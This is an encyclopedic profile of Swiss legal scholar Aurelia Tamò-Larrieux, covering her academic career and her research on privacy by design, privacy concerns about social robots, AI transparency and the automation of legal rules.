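# Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux: career and research in law and technology

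## Who is Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux, and how did she reach her present post?

Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux is a Swiss legal scholar who studies how engineers can build legal rules into technology and how public bodies and companies can use technology to apply the law. Since 1 August 2026 she has been Full Professor of Law and Technology at the University of St. Gallen, where she leads the Chair for Law & Technology. According to the university's notice *Appointment* (2026), she also continues to work part-time at the University of Lausanne.

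Many web profiles still list an earlier employer. She was an assistant professor at Maastricht University in the Netherlands until at least November 2023. Her main post was then as an associate professor at Lausanne until the summer of 2026.

### Her field and its terms

Research on law and technology runs in two directions. One is studying what rules society needs for drones, online platforms or artificial intelligence, and the other is applying computers to the law itself, for instance to search court decisions or check whether a company complies with a rule. *Law and Tech research*, a Maastricht University page on the work of Tamò-Larrieux's former colleagues, uses the names "Law for Technology" and "Technology for Law" for these directions. She works in both, and a few terms recur throughout her publications.

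Data protection by design and by default is the duty to build data protection into a system from the start and to set it to process only the personal data each purpose needs. In the European Union, Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places this duty on the "controller", the company or public body that decides why and how to use personal data. For a wristband that records its wearer's pulse, "by design" means that the maker decides before the product ships how to encrypt the readings, when to delete them, and whether to store them under a code instead of a name. "By default" concerns the initial settings, so any function that shares readings with other users stays off until the wearer turns it on. Engineers help meet both parts of the duty, so a lawyer who studies it has to know something about engineering.

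Legal design uses design methods to make legal texts and procedures easier to understand and use. A legal designer might redraw a rental contract with plain headings and a timeline of deadlines, then test whether tenants can find their notice period. The essay collection *Legal Design* presents the field as interdisciplinary and reliant on insights from legal practice, and its contributors include both practitioners and scholars.

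Automatically processable regulation (APR) means legal rules put in a form that a computer can process and apply, whereas a legal designer writes for human readers. An agency uses APR when it turns the conditions for a housing benefit into software and uses that software to decide each claim. Work of this kind is known more broadly as computational law. Tamò-Larrieux is also interested in the people affected by automation. Trust is a person's attitude to a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it, so people may trust a system that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does.

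### From St. Gallen to a doctorate in Zurich

Tamò-Larrieux returned to take up her present post. She studied law and economics at St. Gallen, where she took her master's degree, then moved to the University of Zurich for her doctorate. *Aurelia Tamò*, a profile from those years on the robotics website Robohub, places her at Zurich's Chair for Information and Communication Law. She held a Doc.CH scholarship, a personal doctoral grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the main public funder of research in Switzerland.

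Her doctoral project dealt with technical measures for data protection. She did part of the work outside a law faculty, as a guest researcher at ETH Zurich's Institute for Pervasive Computing, where computer scientists study computers embedded in everyday surroundings. She also had an extended research stay at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. According to Robohub, her interests at the time included copyright and, more newly, social robots, which are made to interact with people, for example as companions or carers.

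Her thesis became a book, *Designing for Privacy and its Legal Framework* (Tamò-Larrieux, 2018), about data protection by design and by default in the Internet of Things, the household devices, wearables and other objects that collect data and send it over a network. Springer published the hardcover on 13 November 2018, listing the Zurich law faculty as her affiliation. The research won the Issekutz and SIAF award, according to *Aurelia Tamo*, her former staff profile at Maastricht University.

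Tamò-Larrieux did postdoctoral work in Zurich and St. Gallen between her doctorate and her first professorship. At Zurich she belonged to the Center for Information Technology, Society, and Law and the Digital Society Initiative. There she helped create legal software that automatically evaluates the data protection requirements of research projects. A scientist who plans to interview patients or track phone users has to know which duties apply, and normally asks a lawyer or a data protection officer. The tool was an early, practical project in the automation of law, which later became one of her main subjects.

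At St. Gallen she held a personal International Postdoctoral Fellowship, researching trust in automation and the impact of APR. She was also a visiting scholar at the university's Institute of Computer Science. The 2026 appointment began her third period at St. Gallen, after her studies and the fellowship. Before and during her Maastricht years, she taught privacy and data protection at Zurich, St. Gallen and Mykolas Romeris University in Lithuania.

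### Maastricht

Her first professorship was at Maastricht University, as Assistant Professor for Privacy, Security, and Computational Law. The title covered both directions of her field, with privacy and security concerning the regulation of technology and computational law its application to legal rules. Her research there covered data protection, privacy-friendly design, the transparency of automated decisions, APR and trust in automation, and she was a principal investigator on projects about encoding legal norms. She also organised workshops on the ethical, legal and social implications of social robots, and founded initiatives to connect young researchers, including a podcast series where they could present their work.

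She belonged to the Maastricht Law and Tech Lab, a group within the law faculty directed by Gijs van Dijck, where lawyers and computer scientists design and carry out projects together. For Flying Forward 2020, a European project on drones in cities, their task was to turn legislative provisions into code that a machine can interpret. Another team built the Case Law Explorer, which draws a large set of judgments as a network, with each case as a point and each citation as a line between two points. A student can see which decisions later courts cite most, and which cases cluster together, without reading the whole set first. A third team assembled a dataset of more than 22,600 Belgian statutory provisions and had legal experts mark which ones answer a given legal question, to test how well a computer can find the relevant article.

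The lab also took part in a national programme through which the Dutch government put extra money into research capacity in the social sciences and humanities between 2019 and 2025. According to Maastricht University's *Maastricht Law and Tech Lab*, the lab's share of the work was to build a lasting research infrastructure for digital legal studies, starting with a database that links public court decisions and legislation. Radboud University, Tilburg University and the University of Amsterdam were partners.

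A job advertisement shows how much this setting differed from an ordinary law department. In Maastricht University's *Assistant Professor in Computational Law (0.8-1.0 fte)*, with a deadline of 27 November 2022, the faculty sought a colleague for the lab with experience in data science, artificial intelligence, computer science or mathematics. It stated that "legal scholars with a doctrinal focus", who work mainly by interpreting statutes and judgments, "do not fit the profile". The person hired would join the Department of Private Law and work closely with the university's computer scientists. The post was in the same lab as Tamò-Larrieux's, though her title also covered privacy and security.

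At Maastricht, she and van Dijck supervised Stephan Mulders, a practising lawyer and external doctoral candidate, whose project on damages for privacy infringements reflects the more classical side of her work. Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a direct claim to compensation when a breach of the regulation harms them, but it defines damage only very broadly. The loss is easy to measure when a thief uses leaked bank details to empty an account, but many breaches leave victims only with worry about who now holds their medical records or home address. Mulders studies whether, and under which circumstances, courts should award compensation for psychological harm such as anxiety and distress. Refusing all such claims would leave most victims of a leak with nothing, while accepting all of them could make a minor mistake ruinous for a company with millions of customers. Maastricht University dates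 the project to 2020–2024, which are not necessarily the dates of her employment there.

Her departure from Maastricht is easier to date than her arrival. On 15 November 2023 she spoke in Oslo about accountability in the automation of legal processes, at the research centre of Christoph Lutz, with whom she has published on robots and privacy. BI Norwegian Business School's account of the visit, *Research Presentation and Workshop*, describes her as still at Maastricht and as an incoming associate professor at Lausanne. The lab's staff list, Maastricht University's *People*, now lists her under former staff and gives Lausanne as her destination.

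### Lausanne and the teaching of engineers

Tamò-Larrieux became an associate professor in the law faculty at the University of Lausanne and head of its digital and computational law team. She was also a lecturer at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in the same city, according to *Aurelia Tamo-Larrieux*, a speaker profile for the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP) conference. She taught on both campuses and in two languages.

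She teaches *Law and computation I* at EPFL, a course for engineers and computer scientists with 60 places and no law prerequisite. It runs for 14 weeks in the autumn, with two hours of class and one hour of project work a week. Students learn which rules govern digital products, compare the strategies available to regulators, and then study the automation of legal processes. They develop a project in teams and pitch it to the class in the middle of term, and each student submits an individual written assignment at the end. The assigned book is *Guardrails*, by Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, on how societies guide human decisions in the age of AI.

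The University of Lausanne's own courses cover the same subjects from a legal perspective. The Legal Design & Code Lab's *Teaching* describes a course in English on AI governance, which starts with what AI systems can do and then turns to legislation such as the EU's AI Act. One of two courses in French covers the legal problems of the digital age, and the other examines how technology has changed lawyers' work, using Swiss and foreign start-ups as examples. The two Lausanne institutions jointly offer a short continuing-education course for people who already have to apply the AI Act at work, for example by training staff who operate AI systems.

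She also had a coordinating role. Université de Lausanne's *Graduate Assistant SHS Program* (2025), a job notice dated 14 November, advertised a law faculty post for an assistant to work under her and Anouk Neuenschwander. The assistant would support a group of teachers who give law courses to EPFL students as part of EPFL's humanities and social sciences programme, on subjects from human rights and criminal law to intellectual property.

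### The Legal Design & Code Lab

She also founded her own research group in Lausanne, the Legal Design & Code Lab. The first entry in the lab's *Events* is a lunchtime talk on 26 March 2024, about four months after the Oslo visit, so she must have set up the group soon after she arrived, if not before. Its name combines two ways of making law more usable, design for the people who read it and code for the machines that process it. The lab's stated aims are wider and include better access to justice, the governance of AI and platforms, and technology in the public interest.

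The membership in Legal Design & Code Lab's *Researchers* (2024), as the lab last edited it on 27 August 2025, gives a fair picture of a small group with broad interests. Four doctoral candidates worked there:

- Vlada Druta studies artificial intelligence in the courts, including tools that estimate risk in the justice system.
- Manuela Paolini e Silva works on AI regulation and on what people need to know about AI in order to use it.
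- Alice Palmieri examines systemic risk, which in EU platform law is a harm to society at large that can arise from a very large online platform.
- Léonore Cellier investigates consent in the digital economy: what consent is meant to achieve in different areas of law, and what redress people need when it fails.

Johannes David, a master's student with a background in machine learning, worked with them on legal AI tools and access to justice.

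Six outside researchers were affiliated with the lab, five of them from universities where Tamò-Larrieux had worked before. Mulders, Vageesh Saxena and Iris Xu came from Maastricht. Saxena uses machine learning to trace criminal activity in illegal online markets, and Xu studies how personalisation affects what social media users disclose. Clement Guitton and Luka Bekavac came from St. Gallen. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux's frequent co-author on automated law, trained as a telecommunications engineer and once worked in counter-espionage. Bekavac builds tools to make the recommender systems of large platforms more transparent. The sixth, Yongle Chao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, works on rights to access and transfer data. Maastricht, in turn, counts Druta as a joint doctoral candidate.

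The lab held open research meetings every Thursday, where bachelor's and master's students could present unfinished theses for comments. It also took on students living in Lausanne as summer fellows. Speakers at its lunchtime talks in 2024 included Estelle Hary, of the French data protection authority's innovation laboratory, on legal design, and Konrad Kollnig, of the Maastricht lab, on technology that helps regulators protect privacy in mobile apps. In September 2024 the lab took an interactive game about digital law to a festival.

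On 13 May 2025, Tamò-Larrieux and Yaniv Benhamou of the University of Geneva opened the lab's online series of talks on legal design (Digital Law Center, *Let's talk about legal design*, 2025). The first speakers, Helena Haapio and Ebru Metin, spoke on the complexity of legal documents. In June, the lab held an expert workshop on access to justice, followed by a public panel with scholars from Canada, the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong.

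### The return to St. Gallen

Signs of her move to St. Gallen appeared months before the appointment took effect. On 13 January 2026 the university advertised a doctoral position at its Institute for Law and Economics on legal AI for disadvantaged groups, part of one of her funded projects. Universität St. Gallen's *PhD Position 100% in the Field of Law and Tech* (2026) directed questions to her Lausanne e-mail address, and she was still a professor at Lausanne at the time.

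When Tamò-Larrieux took up the chair on 1 August, the University of St.Gallen announced that the Legal Design & Code Lab would move there, without giving a date. The university did not specify whether each of the lab's members would move too, and the doctoral candidates on the 2025 list were enrolled at Lausanne, where she also works part-time. At St.Gallen she plans to continue teaching both law students and students of technical subjects. She also co-leads the Computer Science & Law Europe Network.

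## What did she find about privacy, robots and transparency?

Much of Tamò-Larrieux's work up to 2021 deals with how legal principles apply to machines in practice. In her doctoral book, she studied how engineers can make a device comply with data protection law. She and colleagues from other disciplines then studied whether privacy worries put people off social robots, and whether people trust an automated system more when they know how it works.

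### Data protection in connected devices

Her prize-winning doctoral research, published as *Designing for Privacy and its Legal Framework*, began with the practical difficulty of protecting privacy in connected household devices. These devices collect data continuously and in private places, and many have no screen for reading notices or changing settings. They also tend to have little memory and processing power, which limits the encryption a manufacturer can use. She examined radio tags that identify objects, smart electricity meters, and wearables that track health and fitness.

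To compare law with engineering, she followed personal data through a life cycle of collection, analysis, use, and erasure or recycling. For each phase, she matched the legal principles that apply with technical tools that could help implement them. The principles concern the legality of processing, the design of systems, the rights of individuals, and enforcement. The tools fall into four groups. Security tools such as encryption keep outsiders from the data, and anonymity tools blur or randomise records so they no longer identify one person. Autonomy tools let people set permissions and delete data, and transparency tools show people what a system does with their data.

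Smart meters illustrate how a legal duty can shape design. An old meter gives the supplier one figure for a long period, whereas a smart meter can send readings every few minutes, and their pattern may reveal when a family gets up, goes out or goes on holiday. Article 25 of the GDPR limits the system to the data necessary for each purpose, so the designer has to identify the purposes first.

A grid operator needs to know how much electricity a neighbourhood is drawing to balance supply and demand, but not which house is drawing it. The system can add up the readings of 200 homes, for example, and send only the sum. Billing requires a figure for each household, but a monthly total is enough, so the meter can add up its own readings and send only the result. If electricity is cheaper at night, the meter needs two totals, one for day and one for night. The detailed record of one home's use doesn't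 have to leave the building in any of these cases. The device that adds up the neighbourhood's readings could still store them one by one, but cryptographers address this with schemes that add encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

Bravo notes in *Data management tools* that Article 25(1) of the GDPR calls for "appropriate technical and organisational measures" and gives pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes, as an example. Tamò-Larrieux concluded that regulation leaves developers to work out the technical measures, and that policymakers have to design rules differently if they want data protection by design to work. She also discussed engineering obstacles, including cost, poor usability, incompatible devices, and supposedly anonymous data that someone can trace back to a person. She proposed guidelines for privacy engineering, better education for developers and users,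 and new kinds of privacy professionals.

Edwards, McAuley and Diver (2016) had already raised a more basic doubt in *From Privacy Impact Assessment to Social Impact Assessment*, objecting that privacy by design was too abstract to inform design and that companies often applied it only after making critical business decisions. The usual defence of abstract wording is that one law has to cover meters, hospitals and phone apps, and that a fixed list of techniques would soon be out of date. Tamò-Larrieux addressed the problem by making the duty concrete. One chapter sets out what an imaginary startup launching a wearable should do in each phase of the data's life. This helps with abstraction but less with timing. If a company plans to make money by selling its customers' readings, an engineer who joins later can secure the data but can hardly change the plan.

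The gap between law and engineering remained four years after the book. Elahidoost, Mendez and Matthes (2022) observed that the GDPR mentions "technical measures" without dictating how to implement them, and that the concept is hard to apply because it requires both legal and technical knowledge. In *A Survey on Solutions to Support Developers in Privacy-Preserving IoT Development*, Kühtreiber, Pak and Reinhardt (2022) reviewed aids for the developers who have to do this work. Tamò-Larrieux helped build the Zurich software for checking research projects, which addresses a similar need among scientists.

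### Social robots and the privacy paradox

Christoph Lutz, who studies online participation and privacy at BI Norwegian Business School in Oslo, has published with Tamò-Larrieux on robots since 2015. Unlike a smart meter, a social robot can move into a bedroom or bathroom by itself, and people tend to treat a humanlike machine as a companion and confide in it. Most of the early literature on these privacy risks was conceptual, so the two set out to measure what ordinary people thought.

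They started from the privacy paradox, the gap between the privacy worries people state and what they do or intend to do. Researchers had seen it on social media, where many users said they were worried but kept sharing. A common explanation, the "privacy calculus", is that people weigh risks against benefits and accept the risks when the benefits seem larger.

In *The Robot Privacy Paradox*, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux (2020) analysed answers from 480 US residents recruited in June 2016 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The respondents were 34 years old on average, relatively well educated, and mostly unfamiliar with social robots. They saw pictures of such robots with a teenager, a woman, children and an older person. They then rated their worries from 1 (no concern at all) to 5 (very high concern) and answered questions about trust, benefits, the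 opinions of people around them, and whether they would like such a robot.

Respondents worried most about what companies might do with data. Institutional worries, for example that a manufacturer would sell data or protect it badly, averaged 3.72. Social worries about other people, such as hackers and stalkers, averaged 3.17. Physical worries, about a robot that enters private rooms or damages belongings, averaged 2.22. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux warned that some questions described more extreme events than others, which makes the averages hard to compare exactly.

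They had predicted that worry would lower people's intention to use a robot, but no kind of worry had a significant effect in a statistical model that estimated all the influences together. Still, people with more physical worries tended to trust robots less and see fewer benefits. Perceived benefits and social influence (encouragement from friends and other important people) did raise the intention to use a robot. The model explained 72 to 73 per cent of the variation in respondents' intention.

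The survey is weaker evidence for a paradox than its title suggests. To measure benefits, it asked how comfortable respondents would feel if a robot helped them at work, did household chores or assisted children with homework. Someone comfortable with these uses is already close to wanting a robot, and the answers on benefits and intention overlapped slightly more than a standard test allows. There may therefore have been little variation in intention left for worry to explain. The questions were also about robots in general, so respondents had no particular data practice to accept or refuse.

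The follow-up, *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?* (Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux, 2021), addressed that last problem. In December 2018 the researchers ran an experiment with 292 US residents, again from Mechanical Turk. Participants were randomly assigned to read one of two descriptions of MIMO, a fictional companion robot presented as affordable and useful. In the version read by 143 people, MIMO had a privacy certificate, complied with US and European privacy law, came with privacy-friendly default settings and stored its data locally and more securely. In the version read by the other 149, it had no certificate, broke the law, was switched on by default, ran extra analyses of the user's voice and had worse security. The robot's functions were the same in both versions.

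The two descriptions produced clearly different levels of worry:

| Kind of worry (1–5) | Survey, 2016 | Privacy-friendly MIMO, 2018 | Invasive MIMO, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | 3.72 | 3.14 | 4.22 |
| Social | 3.17 | 2.66 | 3.89 |
| Physical | 2.22 | 2.02 | 2.61 |
| Overall | 2.61 | 2.31 | 3.67 |

This time privacy did affect people's intention to use the robot. Those who read about the invasive MIMO scored 0.65 points lower on a five-point scale, after the researchers accounted for age, gender, education, trust, social influence, scientific interest and general opinion of robots. On a standardised scale, which makes the influences comparable, social influence had the strongest effect, at 0.47. The effect of the invasive version was −0.25, compared with 0.22 for trust and 0.12 for general opinion of robots.

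The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the experiment supports a causal claim that the survey could not. It doesn't show which worry caused the effect, though, because the invasive MIMO was worse in every respect. Some respondents may have rejected it because it was illegal or insecure, without thinking much about their own data. The 0.65-point estimate may also be too low, because the researchers held trust in the robot constant, which excludes any effect the bad description had by reducing trust in MIMO.

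Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux acknowledged that they had measured intentions, whereas the privacy paradox originally concerned behaviour, and that real buyers seldom get such a short, clear account of a product's data practices. Their result is consistent with a meta-analysis they cite of 166 studies with more than 75,000 participants, which found small but significant links between privacy concerns and what people did or intended, although the paradox seemed to hold for social networks. Together, the two robot studies suggest that specific information about a product can change people's plans, while a vague worry has little influence on them.

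Newer work is broadly consistent with these findings but complicates them. In a study that Bielefeld University summarised in September 2023, strict privacy settings increased people's trust in a robot and their willingness to tell it about themselves. When people chose the settings themselves, they liked the robot more and were more willing to discuss personal topics with it. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention* (2022) cites preliminary evidence that customers have fewer privacy concerns about a system with a humanlike body than about one without. If so, people who only read about MIMO may have been more cautious than they would be with the robot in the room. Participants in both of Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux's samples also answered before conversational AI became an everyday product.

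*Rethinking privacy in the age of social robots* objects on philosophical grounds that robot ethicists reduce privacy to the control of information and overlook the need to withdraw from company now and then. A robot that behaves like a person could interfere with that need even if it recorded nothing. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux had gone some way towards this view by including physical privacy. However, of all the concerns listed, their respondents worried least about a robot asking personal questions, with an average score of 1.90.

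### Why disclosure may not produce trust

Tamò-Larrieux and Lutz worked with Heike Felzmann, who worked on bioethics in Galway, and Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, of Leiden University's centre for law and digital technologies. They examined the idea that if people respond to clear information about a robot, companies should be made to provide more of it. The four contributed equally to their first joint paper on AI transparency and listed their names alphabetically, so none of its arguments should be attributed to Tamò-Larrieux alone.

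*Transparency you can trust* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) starts from the GDPR, which makes transparency a core principle. It distinguishes information that people get in advance from explanations they get afterwards. A bank that scores loan applicants by computer has to tell them beforehand which data it uses and for what purpose. A rejected applicant will want to know which factors counted against them. When the paper appeared, legal scholars disagreed on whether the GDPR gave people a right to such an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled this in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check. It held that the person can demand an understandable account of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

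Under the legal model, a user reads the information, weighs it and decides freely. Felzmann and colleagues doubted that this describes most people. A visitor recorded by a smart speaker has usually seen no notice. A company can release so much data that nobody finds the important part. Someone whose devices all come from one provider may be unable to refuse a single practice without losing the rest.

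They then reviewed experiments and user studies on whether transparency makes people trust a system, and the results were mixed. Explanations made users more satisfied with music recommendations and more confident in them. In a study of art recommendations, explanations made users more willing to accept the suggestions but did not increase their trust in the system. In an online course where students graded each other, giving them a lot of information about the grading lowered trust among those who got a worse grade than they expected. Explanations of targeted advertising worked best at a middle level of detail, because people found both vague and very specific ones creepy. Most of these studies came from the United States and few were connected to the GDPR, so it is uncertain how much they show about what the European rules achieve.

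Felzmann and colleagues proposed to treat transparency as part of a relationship. On this view, a company that explains itself also signals that it is willing to answer for what it does. How much that signal means depends on the company's record of telling the truth, not exploiting people who depend on it, delivering what it promises and accepting being held to account. A detailed privacy notice from a company with a history of deception gives people little reason to trust the company. Users can't check all this by themselves, so the approach also depends on regulators and courts to enforce the rules. The paper has 323 citations in the academic database Scopus.

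Some practitioners are more sceptical. In its guide *How company can ensure transparency for their use of AI*, the Swiss law firm VISCHER describes privacy statements as an "alibi exercise" that rarely interests the people they are meant for, and it sees a similar development in AI. Felzmann and colleagues also regard standard notices and consent boxes as inadequate, but they want companies to fit the information to its readers and back it with outside accountability.

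### Transparency by design

The same four researchers turned this into practical guidance a year later. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, took privacy by design as their model because it had started as a set of broad principles and ended up in the GDPR. They wrote mainly for engineers and set out nine principles in three phases:

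| Phase | Principle | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the system | 1. Proactivity | Plan for transparency from the start |
| | 2. Integration | Document the data, labels and algorithms behind decisions |
| | 3. Audience focus | Adapt information to users, regulators and the public |
| Informing people | 4. Data processing | Explain which data the system uses, how, and where humans intervene |
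| | 5. Decision criteria | State the criteria and justify them |
| | 6. Risk disclosure | Name risks such as bias, and the measures against them |
| Managing the system in use | 7. Inspectability | Let qualified outsiders audit and test it |
| | 8. Responsiveness | Answer questions and complaints seriously and in time |
| | 9. Reporting | Publish regular figures on use, accuracy and outcomes |

They wanted more than a description of the data. For example, a developer of software for planning police patrols can truthfully state that it uses the number of drug arrests in each district. Under the fifth principle, the developer also has to justify basing patrols on that number. This use of arrest numbers is open to challenge, because officers make more arrests where they already patrol. For software used in criminal justice, the ninth principle would mean publishing where courts or police use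 it, how many decisions it has made and what happened afterwards.

In the paper, Felzmann and colleagues responded to several objections to transparency. One is that the most accurate systems are often the hardest to explain, and even experts can't always trace how one reached a result. They answered that the required degree of explanation should depend on the context and on how serious the consequences are. In some settings, using a system whose results nobody can trace may be unjustifiable, and the developer should then choose another. Companies also object that openness exposes personal data in the training material, gives away trade secrets and helps people to game the system. In response, the researchers pointed to technical methods that let a regulator verify certain properties of a program without seeing its code or input data.

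Felzmann and colleagues were less confident that openness leads to accountability. Wikipedia records every edit in public, yet the person or bot behind a false statement may never have to justify it. For this reason the last three principles deal with audits, complaints and reports. These still depend on someone with the power to act on what they reveal, and a voluntary framework can't give anyone that power. Felzmann and colleagues conceded that they offered no technical tools, and described the principles as an aid to reflection, somewhere between general ethics guidelines and engineering. They recommended matching the level of transparency to what each audience wants rather than maximizing it.

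EU law has since adopted part of this approach. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty can cover a social robot. An organisation that uses a system to recognise people's emotions generally has to tell them so. For high-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, the Act also requires automatic logs and instructions that let the organisation using the system interpret its output. It gives people a right to an explanation when certain decisions based on these systems significantly affect them.

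## What does she argue about automated law and trust in AI?

Tamò-Larrieux has done most of her work on automated law with two colleagues from St. Gallen. Simon Mayer is a computer science professor who studies connected devices and increasingly autonomous machines. Clement Guitton, a postdoctoral researcher who trained as an engineer and also has degrees in international affairs and finance, studied the political effects of automating law. Tamò-Larrieux contributed her research on privacy by design. The three argue that automation can make law cheaper to apply and easier to understand, but that anyone who turns a rule into code makes legal choices, which the public should be able to see and dispute. Guitton is the first author of most of their joint papers, so these arguments are the group's rather than hers alone.

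### From a legal rule to code

The group uses the term automatically processable regulation (APR) broadly, for benefit calculators, software that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, and factory robots whose programs refer to safety standards. Its definition requires a clear intention to have a computer process the rule, so a statute that a ministry merely posts online would not count. Researchers had already turned British nationality law into a decision tree in the 1980s, and later systems added shared legal vocabularies and then machine learning.

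A rule about overtaking shows where the difficulty lies. It comes from Guitton, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible automatically processable regulation*, a paper Tamò-Larrieux helped to draft. Traffic rules commonly require "a suitable gap in front of the road user you plan to overtake". A human driver judges this by eye, but a self-driving car needs a threshold. The paper's method for getting from one to the other has roughly four steps:

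1. Several people with different roles in the project read the rule separately. They mark the vague words, here "suitable", and write down what they think each one means.
2. They compare their notes and try to agree on an interpretation within the spirit of the law. They have to decide, for instance, how the gap should vary with speed, acceleration and weather.
3. They write the result in a controlled language, a restricted form of English that lawyers can read and that is easier to turn into code. It might say: "If the gap is at least the distance the car travels in three seconds, the car may overtake."
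4. A programmer writes code that compares the measured gap with this threshold, and the team documents why it chose it.

The three-second figure is invented, but a real team would have to pick some number. At 80 km/h, a car covers about 67 metres in three seconds and 44 metres in two. If the gap is 55 metres, a car using a two-second rule would overtake, while one using a three-second rule would stay behind, and the phrase "suitable gap" is too vague to show which is right. When a team can't agree, Guitton and colleagues suggest coding every proposed interpretation and telling the user that another one exists. The system could also hand uncertain cases to a person. Sometimes the team should conclude that it can't automate the rule.

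Rules with clear numbers, such as overtime law, can also be hard to code correctly. In one American case, truck drivers and a dairy disagreed about a missing comma in a list of work exempt from overtime pay. The list ended with "packing for shipment or distribution". The drivers said this exempted only packing, so the dairy owed them overtime for distributing its goods. The court agreed, and the dairy settled for $5 million, as Wiles (2026) notes in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A programmer working without a lawyer could easily have coded the dairy's reading without noticing the drivers'.

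### Measuring open texture

In *The challenge of open-texture in law*, Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues (2024) tried to make it possible to measure a law's open texture before a team starts coding it. Legal words such as "reasonable" have open texture because their application to a new case is not settled in advance. A duty to "drive safely" has a lot of it, unlike a speed limit of 100 km/h. With such a measurement, the team would know whether the law was worth automating.

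One obstacle to automating law is that people can dispute the meaning of words that seemed clear. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court had to decide whether unbuckling a seat belt at a red light counted as doing so "while driving", and held that it did. In Texas, a woman who was 34 weeks pregnant contested a ticket for driving in a lane reserved for cars with at least two occupants. She argued that if the law now treated a foetus as a person for the purposes of abortion, it should also do so on the road.

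The researchers therefore describe open texture as a lever that can tip either way. One force on it is the wording of the text. Another is outside pressure from people and institutions, such as a litigant who challenges a settled meaning or an authority that issues guidelines to narrow a vague one. The pivot's position represents how readily a term responds to this pressure, which depends on the merit of the challenge and how much society cares about the subject at the time.

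They tested part of this model with 26 people who marked open-textured terms in legislation. Pairs of annotators reached an average agreement of 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the simpler task of flagging clauses that contain open texture, four annotators gave similar results to a group of 24, which suggests that a small team could screen a law. However, two people can agree that "suitable" is open-textured and still disagree about what it means. The experiment also collected annotations at only one point in time, whereas the lever model implies that a later court case can change the result.

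A law with few open-textured words can still be hard to code. In *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) examined European rules on how long truck drivers may work, which a device in the vehicle checks automatically. They found that even terms that the regulation defines, such as "driving time", caused problems in code. Disputes over such calculations have reached courts in Spain, France and Germany.

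*Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues, 2025) uses large language models to find these terms because human annotators are slow. Translating a rule into code is riskier than finding its vague words. When Wiles asked GPT-4 to turn four English legal statements into formal code, three of the translations ran and looked right but contained the wrong rule. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result doesn't show how often current models fail. It does show that someone has to compare the code with the law as well as run it.

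### Kinds of systems and their risks

The risks also depend on what a system is for. In *A Typology of Automatically Processable Regulation*, Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer classify projects along three dimensions. The first is the project's main aim, usually either to make law more accessible or to make legal work more efficient. The second is how far the interests of sponsors, builders and users diverge, and the third is how much of the work computers do without human involvement. A free website that estimates a family's benefits may contain the same rules as a program that decides the family's claim, but a mistake in the program can stop the payments, while a mistake on the website leaves the official decision open.

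For *Responsible automatically processable regulation*, the researchers started from a list of problems that they had drawn from the literature and checked against ten real projects by interviewing people involved. They grouped the problems into 13 issues and added questions and remedies for each:

| Issue | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Developers decide alone what "suitable" means | Record competing interpretations |
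| Changing norms | A lighting system follows an outdated standard | Write code in modules that are easy to update |
| Interdisciplinarity | Engineers overlook a disputed comma | Train the whole team on hard cases early |
| Agency | A car refuses to cross a red light in an emergency | Provide a deliberate override |
| Natural pace | A robot judge decides child custody in seconds | Delay the delivery of the decision |
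| Workforce | A research tool replaces paralegals | Analyse costs and benefits, and debate public projects |
| Transparency of the code | Citizens assume that official tax software is correct | Publish the code and the reasons behind it |
| Transparency of the process | An insurer is afraid to report a regulator's coding error | Set up a neutral channel with enough staff |
| Affordability | People can't pay for a legal tool | Subsidise it or offer it free |
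| Usability | A tool buries laypeople in court decisions | Test it with representative users |
| Responsibility | Clerks approve wrong rejections and nobody answers for them | Put one person in charge of each stage |
| Reality | A public calculator and the office's system disagree | Use one system for both, or label the simulation |
| Contestability | A court's software wrongly rejects a valid claim | Let people contest both the code and the decision |

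Some of these remedies are stronger than others. Delaying a custody decision gives the parents time to prepare, but nobody examines their case more carefully in the meantime. Publishing code is more useful, although the researchers report that public bodies have refused to release theirs even when the law required them to. When the paper appeared, the researchers had held one expert workshop on the framework and still planned to test it with users, so the list of issues has better support than the claim that the remedies work.

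The entry on agency is relevant to how strictly a machine should obey the law. Guitton and colleagues consider it essential that AI systems comply with legal standards, but they also want people to be able to break a rule after a clear warning. For example, a driver with a medical emergency should be able to weigh the risk and cross a red light. Their political reason is that disobedience has helped to change unjust laws, and a machine that makes it impossible would remove that way of changing them. The argument covers humans who overrule a machine, but not when an AI system should depart from the law on its own judgement. Wiles, who is not part of the group, takes a different approach and writes rules directly into the program of a robotic guard dog so that its owner can trace why it acted as it did.

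### "AI and Law" and its critics

Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and Mayer brought these arguments together in *AI and Law* (2025), on which Tamò-Larrieux and Guitton share first authorship. The book examines how automation changes the making, analysis and application of legal rules, whereas most writing on AI and law is about how the law should regulate AI. Its thesis is that society needs to debate the democratic legitimacy of automating legal processes, and that this debate has to take account of what is technically feasible and what each project gives up. Citizens may not accept a system even if it is efficient. The book illustrates this with the film *Elysium*, in which a parolee argues with a robot parole officer and then puts on a mocking robot voice to turn down its offer to let him talk to a human.

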